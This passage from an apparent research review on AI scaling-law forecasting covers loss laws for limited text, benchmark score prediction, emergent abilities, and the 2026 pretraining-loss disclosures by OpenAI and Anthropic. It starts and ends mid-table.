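If half the loss is irreducible, a slope of 0.141 corresponds to a b of 0.28. The table shows predictions based on three interpretations of this slope for a model with a loss of 3.0 nats. Both the loss and its irreducible part are hypothetical.

| Reading of the measured slope of 0.141 | Loss with 1,000 times more text |
|---|---|
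| No floor, and the whole loss shrinks | 1.13 |
| Floor of 1.5, b = 0.141 | 2.07 |
| Floor of 1.5, b = 0.28 | 1.71 |

The 38% in the forecast above follows the derivation and applies to the reducible loss, as in the second row. If the floor is that high, the third row agrees better with the measurements, and the reducible loss would fall to 14%.

Theory and experiment can still agree despite this problem. In the theory, the loss of a model trained on U tokens is the value of H_n at its usable context. A floor therefore flattens the curves used to fit γ and b in the same way, as long as both fits cover about the same range of losses. Subtracting the floor would raise both γ and b, and the formula could hold with a higher exponent on each side. This can't be checked yet, because the corrected values depend on E, which nobody knows for these collections.

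Until someone answers it, Kaplan's 0.095 is a fairer comparison than Chinchilla's constants, since Kaplan also fitted the whole loss and varied a limited dataset. The Chinchilla runs also differ because they used nearly all their text only once. Studies of tuned training on repeated text match the design most closely. Xu's fit gave an exponent of 0.125 with a low loss floor, and Kim's gave 0.37 with a high one.

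### The claim that the exponent is always about one-third

In the most direct reply to the theory, *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the exponents of current language models do not depend on the details of the text. On their account, better or worse text would change coefficients such as B but not the exponents.

A language model uses the softmax function to turn its raw scores into probabilities. As the model becomes confident about the next token, softmax shrinks the correction from each training step. Liu and Gore draw on earlier work showing that the loss then falls as the inverse cube root of training time, whatever the data. In a single pass through the text, every step uses new tokens, so the amount of text grows in proportion to training time and the data exponent is also about 1/3. Across four Pythia models, they measured time exponents between 0.31 and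 0.37. They also point out that 1/3 lies between Hoffmann's published exponent of 0.28 and Besiroglu's 0.37.

They suggest that each theory could be right at a different stage of training. An exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 would describe early training, when the model still spreads its predictions over many tokens, and an exponent of 1/3 would describe later training.

This may be so, but the two exponents also measure different things. Liu and Gore subtract a fitted floor, and if about 58% of the loss on WikiText were irreducible, the measured slope of 0.141 would correspond to a b of 1/3. Their exponent also describes how loss falls as a model takes more training steps. Cagnetta and colleagues trained their models for many epochs, until more steps would have helped little if at all, and the models with less text still ended with a higher loss. Their experiments are closer to the situation of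 a developer who has run out of text.

There is some evidence that the exponent depends on the text. The measured exponents for TinyStories and WikiText do not overlap when the fits use the same number of points, from five to eight, and the theory correctly predicts which collection has the steeper curve. Different floors could also produce part of this difference. In experiments with filters, Ardalani also found different exponents for different text after subtracting a floor. However, Barkeshli and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.41 on real text, which is closer to 1/3 than to 0.14. A good way to decide between the theories would be to train the same models on two collections with very different values of γ and subtract a carefully estimated floor from each.

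### Longer contexts and other learners

No independent team seems to have repeated the measurements. Repeating them would not take much work or compute, since the code and data are public and the GPT-2-type runs took between a few minutes and two days on a single GPU.

Nakaishi (2026) reviewed the paper for a Japanese research seminar in August 2026, in *SNLP2026 中石 発表スライド(Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language)*. Nakaishi praises the derivation but estimates the usable context in the experiments at only about 10 tokens, somewhat less than the few tens that the researchers give. Nakaishi also asks what happens once structures larger than a sentence begin to matter. A plot or a chain of reasoning may follow different statistics from grammar and common phrases, and a model may need much longer to learn to use it.

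Nakaishi also notes that the theory assumes, without explaining, that transformers learn quickly once a correlation becomes visible and that the statistics of language follow power laws. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, offers a possible explanation for the power laws. He studies text generated by randomly chosen grammars and derives from them both Zipf's law and a dependence of next-token uncertainty on context length like the one seen in language models. If this explanation is right, γ reflects the way grammar nests phrases within phrases, and it might be possible to calculate γ without training a model.

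The formula also assumes that a model cannot use a token n places back until the pairwise correlation at that distance stands out from the noise. Learners without this limit could do better. Convolutional networks avoid it on artificial data with a hierarchical structure. They apply the same small detector at every position, so they can combine evidence from many places in the text and learn from fewer examples than transformers do. Cagnetta and colleagues doubt that this advantage carries over directly to natural language, but they think some undiscovered architecture or training method might have a larger data exponent.

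## Benchmark scores of released models

To predict how many exam questions a model will answer correctly, a developer needs the second link of the forecast, from loss in nats to benchmark scores. Researchers have studied this link mostly by testing models that other people trained, which takes far less compute than training their own. Developers seldom publish the losses of those models, so many studies relate benchmark scores to training compute or to one another instead.

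### Two-step and direct forecasts

A two-step forecast predicts loss from compute and then converts the loss into a score. The conversion is usually an S-shaped curve, because a score levels off near guessing at one end and near 100% at the other. For a test with four choices per question, it might be

score = 25% + 75% × 1/(1 + e^((L − 2.0)/0.1))

The midpoint of 2.0 nats and the width of 0.1 are made up, and a forecaster would fit them to real models. This curve gives a score of 26% at a loss of 2.4, 62.5% at 2.0 and 99% at 1.6. Small errors in the predicted loss matter most where the score is rising fastest. An error of 0.02 nats changes the score by nearly 4 points at the midpoint but by only 0.3 points at a loss of 2.4.

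A direct forecast skips the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose the formula

−ln Q = F / C^f

where Q is the share of correct answers, C is training compute, and F and f are constants fitted for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale Q so that guessing counts as 0. The formula also produces an S-shape. If f is 0.3 and a model scores 10%, four successive tenfold increases in compute raise the score to 32%, 56%, 75% and 86%. OpenAI used a similar method to forecast GPT-4's coding scores, extending a power law for the average logarithm of the pass rate from models with about a thousandth of the compute.

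Krajewski and colleagues compared the two methods on models of up to 17 billion parameters that they trained on up to 350 billion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics. They fitted each method to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

| Method | Average error in points | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 1.5 | 2.0% |
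| Direct, power law with a bend | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two-step, straight line from loss to score | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two-step, S-curve from loss to score | 4.7 | 6.4% |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors of the two-step forecasts to errors in the first step carrying over into the second. Across all twelve benchmarks, the direct power law was off by 2.0 points on average, with errors ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are good results, but the forecasts extrapolate much less far than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss.

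The direct law assumes a fixed number of tokens per parameter, so ten times the compute requires about 3.2 times the text. A developer who has run out of text cannot keep to that ratio. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a version with separate terms for N and D, the Chinchilla form without a floor, but it does not distinguish fresh tokens from repeated ones. In a two-step forecast, the developer could predict loss with a law for repeated text and leave the second step, from loss to benchmark score, unchanged. This would work only if models trained on repeated text score as well as other models with the same loss, which the comparison did not test.

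### Why scores are less regular than loss

In a typical multiple-choice test, a model is right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than any other listed answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that the result therefore also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. If the correct answer out of four has a probability of 0.4, the model is right when the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong when one of them has 0.6.

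The invented example below follows five models of increasing size on two questions. Each model gives the correct answer the same probability on both.

| Model | Correct answer | Penalty in nats | Strongest wrong answer, question 1 | Strongest wrong answer, question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.97 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 1.27 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
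| 5 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The penalty falls by about a third of a nat at every step. The first three models get question 1 wrong and the last two get it right. All five get question 2 wrong. If every question on a benchmark were like question 1, accuracy would jump from 0 to 100% between the third and fourth models, although nothing unusual happened to the loss.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five families of public models. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' results and their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. When they divided that probability by the total for all the listed answers, the share fell to 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations further. Averaging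 over many questions does not remove the problem, because a shift in probability between two wrong answers can change the result on one question but not on another.

A forecaster could also try to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers. These probabilities tend to rise with the correct answer's probability as compute grows, but they vary by several orders of magnitude for any given probability of the correct answer.

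Lourie and colleagues found a linear law in 39% of cases, or 18 of 46 tasks from an earlier study. On the other 28 tasks, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, changed direction or got worse as the loss improved.

The text used to measure loss also mattered. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a described event, models trained on two web collections fell on the same curve when the researchers measured loss on web pages. When they measured it on code, one collection looked much better. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better.

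Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers design their studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study but rose cleanly in another that gave the models a different number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ showed no trend in a study whose models covered only a narrow range of losses, but they did show one over a wider range. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may make scaling laws for benchmark scores more reliable.

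Krajewski's results are more encouraging partly because the conditions were easier. All the models in the main experiment shared one training recipe and one mixture of text. The power-law fit also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, so it can describe how a score grows once a model starts to improve on a task, but it gives little information about when that improvement will start.

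*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a chosen formula to predict how a model's score will develop. The network is trained on the records of public models and bases its predictions on the model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves. The method needs scores from part of the training run, so it cannot give a forecast before training starts.

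### Abilities that appear at a threshold

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating the scores of small models, because those scores show no progress.

Critics replied that the scoring method may create the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is correct. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.8 produces the full answer 11% of the time. That rate rises to 35% at 0.9, 60% at 0.95, and 90% at 0.99. A steady improvement on single tokens then looks like a sudden gain in ability. If this is the whole explanation, a forecaster can track the probability of the correct tokens instead.

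Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that this does not fully explain. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them repeatedly during training on twelve sets of tasks. When they plotted scores against loss, models of all three sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one with the same loss.

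On eight of the twelve task sets, scores improved from the beginning. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K. On these, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats, after which scores rose.

For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also used two measures that can change gradually. The average probability of the correct answer showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score of a model that gives all four answers equal probability. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right.

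A forecaster who uses a loss threshold needs to know its value precisely, because a small difference in the threshold can greatly change the compute needed to reach it. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.4, the irreducible loss is 1.8, and the compute exponent is 0.15. Reaching a threshold of 2.2 would take (0.6/0.4)^(1/0.15), or about 15 times, as much compute, while reaching 2.1 would take about 100 times as much.

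The threshold is hard to find in advance. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and up to 500 billion training tokens, and all of them scored close to guessing on the four hard task sets. Someone with only those models would not have known that a threshold existed. The value of 2.2 also applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenizer.

### Predicting one score from others

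Compute is a poor guide to scores when models come from different developers, because some developers' models score much higher than others' for the same compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) replaced compute with a measure of general capability. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks and found that one combination of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three for about 97%. The first combination is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

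Their method has two parts:

capability = efficiency × log C + constant

score on a new task = S-curve of (weighted sum of the three capabilities)

The efficiency and the constant differ between families, but the weights in the second formula are the same for every model. Within a family, the line explained over 90% of the variation in the first capability.

Ruan and colleagues tried this on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. They fitted the curves to weaker models, most of which did poorly on the tasks, and the curves predicted where stronger models would start to succeed. Forecasts from compute alone were much worse. In a similar test, the team used models that scored more than 10 points below GPT-4 to predict how well it would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. Programming skill had a large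 weight in that forecast.

Those models already existed, so the researchers could have favoured choices that happened to work. To guard against this, they published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The forecasts for the supposedly emergent tasks held up well. On GSM8K, the forecast for models that answered without writing out their reasoning was somewhat off, though it was still more accurate than one based on compute.

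This is the best evidence here that scores on a specific task can be forecast, but the forecast starts from the finished model's scores on other tests. Before training a model, a developer would first have to predict its capabilities from compute, using the line fitted to its model family. That prediction assumes that the new model is trained in much the same way and on much the same text as its predecessors, and a shortage of text would change both.

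The method can work with a small set of models. In forecasts of how prompting techniques help on GSM8K, 12 well-chosen models gave almost the same curves as all 47 that Ruan and colleagues used for fitting.

### The best score to expect from a given amount of compute

Released models have usually gone through post-training, and two versions of the same pretrained model can score very differently. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore predict how well a model can score after good post-training, given its pretraining compute, rather than an average score. They used about 5,000 existing results, largely from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and tested about 2,400 more models.

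For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve that 98% of models should fall on or below:

score = floor + range × 1/(1 + e^(−(u + v × log C)))

The fit penalises the curve 49 times as much for each point it lies below a model's score as for each point it lies above one, which pushes the curve towards the top of the scores. The fit does not simply use the highest score at each level of compute, because a single odd model could set it. For example, a model whose name begins with "Benchmaxx", built on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, scored 83% on BBH, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%.

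Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the curves to one period and checked them against the next. The table gives the attainable scores for 10^24 operations, based on all four periods.

| Benchmark | Subject | Attainable score | Curve from one period to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Rose early on |
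| BBH | Varied hard tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard mathematics problems | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

"Stable" here means that the share of new models on or below the old curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is lenient towards curves that are too high, because a curve far above every model would miss by exactly 2 points. A second measure, which does penalise such curves, was also steady on the four stable benchmarks. Knowing the compute helped less than one might expect. The S-curves missed the intended share by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

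The periods were also only a few months long, and Zhang and colleagues checked only amounts of compute that the earlier models had covered, so they did not test predictions for much larger models. The additional models extend the test to releases up to March 2026. The old curves stayed above nearly all of the best new results, except on MATH Level 5, where the attainable score rose mainly for models with the most compute.

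The changes look larger when the forecast uses model size. In a separate fit, the attainable MATH score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. The MMLU-Pro increase can be consistent with a stable compute curve, because developers now train small models on much more text, which takes more compute. A shortage of new text would make it harder to keep improving small models this way.

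Post-training probably explains much of the shift in the MATH curve. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the MMLU-Pro curve but far below the curves for MATH and IFEval, the two benchmarks whose curves shifted. If so, a forecaster could use pretraining compute to predict scores on tests of knowledge, but would also have to predict progress in post-training for tests of mathematics.

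It is less clear whether the curves hold for the most capable models. The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 500 times the compute in the table. Among leading models with known compute, scores on a hard subset of GPQA still rose with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition showed no relationship to it.

### Skills and thresholds in theory

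Theories of learning could help most where small models show no progress, because there is no trend to extrapolate. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume the scaling law for loss and use a statistical argument to connect loss to competence at basic skills. They conclude that a model becomes competent at individual skills and at combinations of several skills at about the same scale.

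This is surprising because a thousand basic skills can form about 41 billion groups of four, and a model could hardly practise each group separately. Arora and Goyal argue that it doesn't need to, because scaling laws imply a very efficient kind of learning.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) offers a reason why an ability might appear suddenly. It treats skills as points in a random network, where a link between two skills means that the model can combine them. If each skill has c links on average, the share of skills in the largest connected group, S, satisfies

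S = 1 − e^(−c × S)

When c is below 1, the only solution is zero, so in a large network almost no skills belong to one big group. The share is 18% at 1.1 links, 58% at 1.5, and 80% at 2. A gradual increase in links can therefore produce a threshold like the one Du and colleagues observed. Tasks that need skills of several difficulty levels should improve more smoothly, because their accuracy averages many such curves.

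Neither theory seems to have been used to forecast a named ability before models had it. To predict when a model will learn to multiply, for example, a forecaster would need to know which skills multiplication requires and how many links connect them. Nobody knows how to measure this in text or in a model. The theory of quanta has the same problem. Ruan's published forecasts covered named tasks, but they came from fitted curves.

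### Causes that released models do not separate

Scores of released models show which things go together, but not which of them caused an improvement. Two models from Ruan's data illustrate the problem:

| | BLOOM | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 176 billion | 2.7 billion |
| Training tokens | 366 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| HellaSwag | 76% | 75% |
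| MMLU | 31% | 58% |

Phi-2 used a seventeenth of BLOOM's compute but matched it on HellaSwag and did far better on MMLU. These scores are consistent with several explanations. Phi-2 trained on about four times as many tokens. Its developers also used synthetic text, which may have taught it more per token or may have resembled exam questions. Some test questions might also have been in the training data.

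Leakage is especially hard to rule out. Taking the 98th percentile protects a curve from a single model trained on the test questions, but not from a practice common among developers, such as training on tasks similar to the test. Zhang and colleagues looked for leakage by comparing scores on the 2025 AIME with scores on an older mathematics benchmark. Models released after the competition did slightly better on it than their scores on the older benchmark predicted, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). With only 90 models, the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

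Controlled experiments can separate some of these causes. Krajewski and colleagues kept their recipe but trained on web pages alone instead of a mixture of web pages, code and mathematics. Scores on code and mathematics fell to the level of guessing, while general question answering still improved predictably with compute. This effect would be less clear on a leaderboard, because models from different developers differ in much more than their training text.

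A curve of benchmark scores against compute, like the law OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's loss, includes the benefit of additional text, so it may overestimate the scores of a developer who can add only compute. To measure any overestimate, researchers would have to train models with increasing compute on a fixed set of text and record their benchmark scores as well as their loss.

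## Loss curves from inside the laboratories, and gains made after pretraining

OpenAI published its successful forecast of GPT-4's loss without disclosing the model's size or training compute. For more than three years after that, the leading developers released very little about the losses of their best models. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic published the losses of its own models less than two weeks later. These figures show how loss and capability have moved together in the most capable models, but not the resources used to train those models.

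### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. He therefore wants developers to compare their progress by loss. He also proposes they agree that none of them will go below a given loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

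OpenAI measured its models' losses on a fixed set of its own code held out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 nats for GPT-3.5 (perplexity 2.7), 0.91 for GPT-4 (2.5) and 0.76 (2.1) for a model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70.

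In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, plotted pretraining loss against release date and fitted two straight lines. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7 times as fast. They left out an unreleased OpenAI model with an even lower loss. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

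The forecast depends heavily on which rate is used. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761. Released models would reach Pachocki's range in about five months if they kept improving at the new rate, but would need almost three years at the old one.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

OpenAI has not said what caused the change. The simplest explanation is that it fixed its pretraining problems, applied several years of accumulated research at once, and then used compute it already had for a few larger runs. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. That date is very close to METR's February break.

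If this is right, the rate of 0.156 a year is a poor guide to the future, because a backlog runs out. The average since GPT-3.5's release in 2022, about 0.057 a year, would be a better guide, and at that rate the loss would reach 0.70 in about a year. The unreleased model's loss of 0.732 shows that the fall has not stopped yet, but a backlog could easily last this long.

More compute could also account for the whole change. Suppose that OpenAI's models follow a compute exponent of 0.15, the value in the earlier example with a and b both at 0.3. The compute needed to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 then depends on the irreducible loss of the test code, which nobody outside OpenAI can estimate:

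| Assumed irreducible loss | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 18 times |
| 0.6 | 66 times |

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, which would amount to a 125-fold rise in three years. A developer that had held back its pretraining runs for that long could achieve the fall with compute alone, even in the last row. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same graph with compute on the horizontal axis, which would do much to settle the matter.

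Anthropic's data point to better methods as the explanation for recent gains. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, often much less. That is under a fifth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which came out a year earlier. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithms have improved so fast that training compute is a much worse guide to capability than loss. Compute still matters indirectly, since the company uses it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

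Some of the better methods may have come from AI systems. Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to them. His prediction isn't evidence about early 2026, and ordinary human research would be enough for gw's account. To show that AI assistance caused the break, OpenAI would have to identify the improvements and say how its researchers found them.

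Finally, part of the break may be a measurement artefact. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per token would then equal 0.859 per old token, a real improvement of about 0.05 nats over GPT-4 that the graph does not show. Correcting for this would roughly double the rate of improvement before 2026, so the later rate would be about four times the earlier one instead of seven times.

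The philosopher Toby Ord raised two other doubts. He suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. He also notes that newer models train more heavily on code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss in general. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training cutoffs. Losses on the three were strongly correlated. This weakens Ord's second objection, although OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more than the developers of those models did.

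Anthropic's losses are an independent check, since they come from other models and other data. The two companies' figures are not on a common scale, but each shows a trend:

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
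| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by 0.020 a year on average. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased model, it fell by 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. This comparison exaggerates the speedup if Mythos Preview also existed inside the company for months before its release. METR judges that Anthropic's loss has fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

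The explanation that best fits both companies' data is therefore that OpenAI caught up after a long delay. Neither an artefact alone nor a sudden industry-wide advance is likely to explain OpenAI's break. How much of the catching up came from compute and how much from better methods is unknown.

### What the losses imply about scarce text

OpenAI's graph partly supports the view that pretraining had stalled. As thezvi notes, the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training. Raschka reads the same graph as proof that pretraining is not plateauing, which is true of 2026.

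But a shortage of text is a poor explanation for the flat stretch, because the supply of human writing did not suddenly grow in early 2026, when the loss began to fall quickly. OpenAI also released a larger model, GPT-4.5, in the middle of the flat period, and its loss was 0.876, well below GPT-4o's 0.904. OpenAI could evidently lower the loss by enlarging the model, but it either chose to build most of its other models on cheaper ones or could not yet scale reliably.

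The 2026 data do not show that text is plentiful. OpenAI may have run short of good text and compensated with synthetic text, stricter filtering or better-regularised training on repeated text. The test set also consists entirely of code. Developers can test machine-written code by running it, so they can produce good synthetic code more easily than good synthetic prose. A model could therefore get much better at predicting OpenAI's codebase even if new novels and newspapers were scarce.

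The break also shows the risk of extrapolating loss over time. Extending the old line from February to November 2026 would have given a predicted loss about 0.10 nats too high. A scaling law might have done better because it predicts loss from N, D and U, but OpenAI has not disclosed any of them. Outsiders therefore cannot use the largest models to test the laws for repeated text.

### Equal losses, unequal abilities

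In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he objects to using loss alone to limit development, mainly because it misses everything that happens in post-training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward. This can greatly improve the model's ability to solve problems without improving the text prediction it learned in pretraining.

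Kaplan compares losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The figures in the table below are from 机器之心.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
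| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased Claude, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the same pairs for GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and the three Sonnets, apart from rounding. It adds that each company measured loss on its own code, so only comparisons within a company mean much. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as the public can use them.

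The clearest case is the gap between GPT-4o and o3, where the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002 nats. OpenAI's o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o to three decimal places, which suggests that both started from the same pretrained model, and the three Sonnets may also share one. If so, these comparisons are close to controlled experiments in which only post-training changed. They are consistent with the earlier evidence that loss tracks capability among models trained in the same way, because these models were trained differently after pretraining.

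Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 nats would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

For the seven most recent Anthropic models, by contrast, ranking by loss gives almost the same order as ranking by capability, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The one exception is the unreleased August model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower index score. These models were all made within six months, presumably with similar post-training, so loss is a good guide to capability here. However, their scores also rose over time, so any other quantity that improved steadily over those months would have ranked them nearly as well.

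Kaplan also objects that developers could get around a limit on loss. A developer could make its model's loss look worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, and would give up almost nothing because customers do not pay for low loss. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Either response would weaken the link between loss and capability that forecasters now rely on.

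### Why the capability trend did not break in 2026

If loss measures part of a model's intelligence, a sevenfold speed-up should show up in benchmark scores. METR found no break in 2026 in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own index. According to Techkoll, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a research note on December 5. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length before answering. Both indexes let models write as much as they need, so a model can score higher by improving at this even if its loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of output tokens before 2026 and mainly in loss since then.

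The capability trend did break earlier. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration of its index to April 2024, around the time reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning arrived. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat then. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 and still active, nostalgebraist (2024) finds that each company's index growth roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If reinforcement learning caused the 2024 acceleration, it may have reached Anthropic later, and Anthropic's acceleration would not require help from coding agents.

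METR's explanation has its own difficulty, because it requires one source of progress to slow as the other speeds up. Suppose each 0.01-nat fall in loss adds one index point and the index rises by 16.6 points a year. At the old rate, falling loss would add about 2 points a year and better use of output tokens the other 14. At the new rate, falling loss alone would add nearly 16. Progress in using output tokens would have to have almost stopped in the same month that the loss began to fall quickly.

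A fall in loss may be worth less than that. But from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, neither of which reasons at length, the index rose by 3.6 points for every 0.01 nats that loss fell, which would make the coincidence even greater. The note is only a preliminary hypothesis, and METR says it received less review than the organisation's research reports. One good test would be to give old and new models the same benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. If the explanation is right, the scores should show a break in early 2026. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's models can complete more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, which already hints at this.

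### Forecasting the gains from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has fitted curves of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems and measured how often they solved similar problems that they had not seen. Their curve is

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C₀/C)^z)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C₀ is the amount that achieves half the possible gain, and z sets how sharply the score rises. Unlike a power law for loss, the curve has a known range, because a score cannot exceed 100%, though the ceiling may be much lower.

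The ceiling is hard to estimate from the early part of a run. In this invented example, both models start at 20% and z is 1:

| Compute | Ceiling of 60%, C₀ = 10 | Ceiling of 100%, C₀ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
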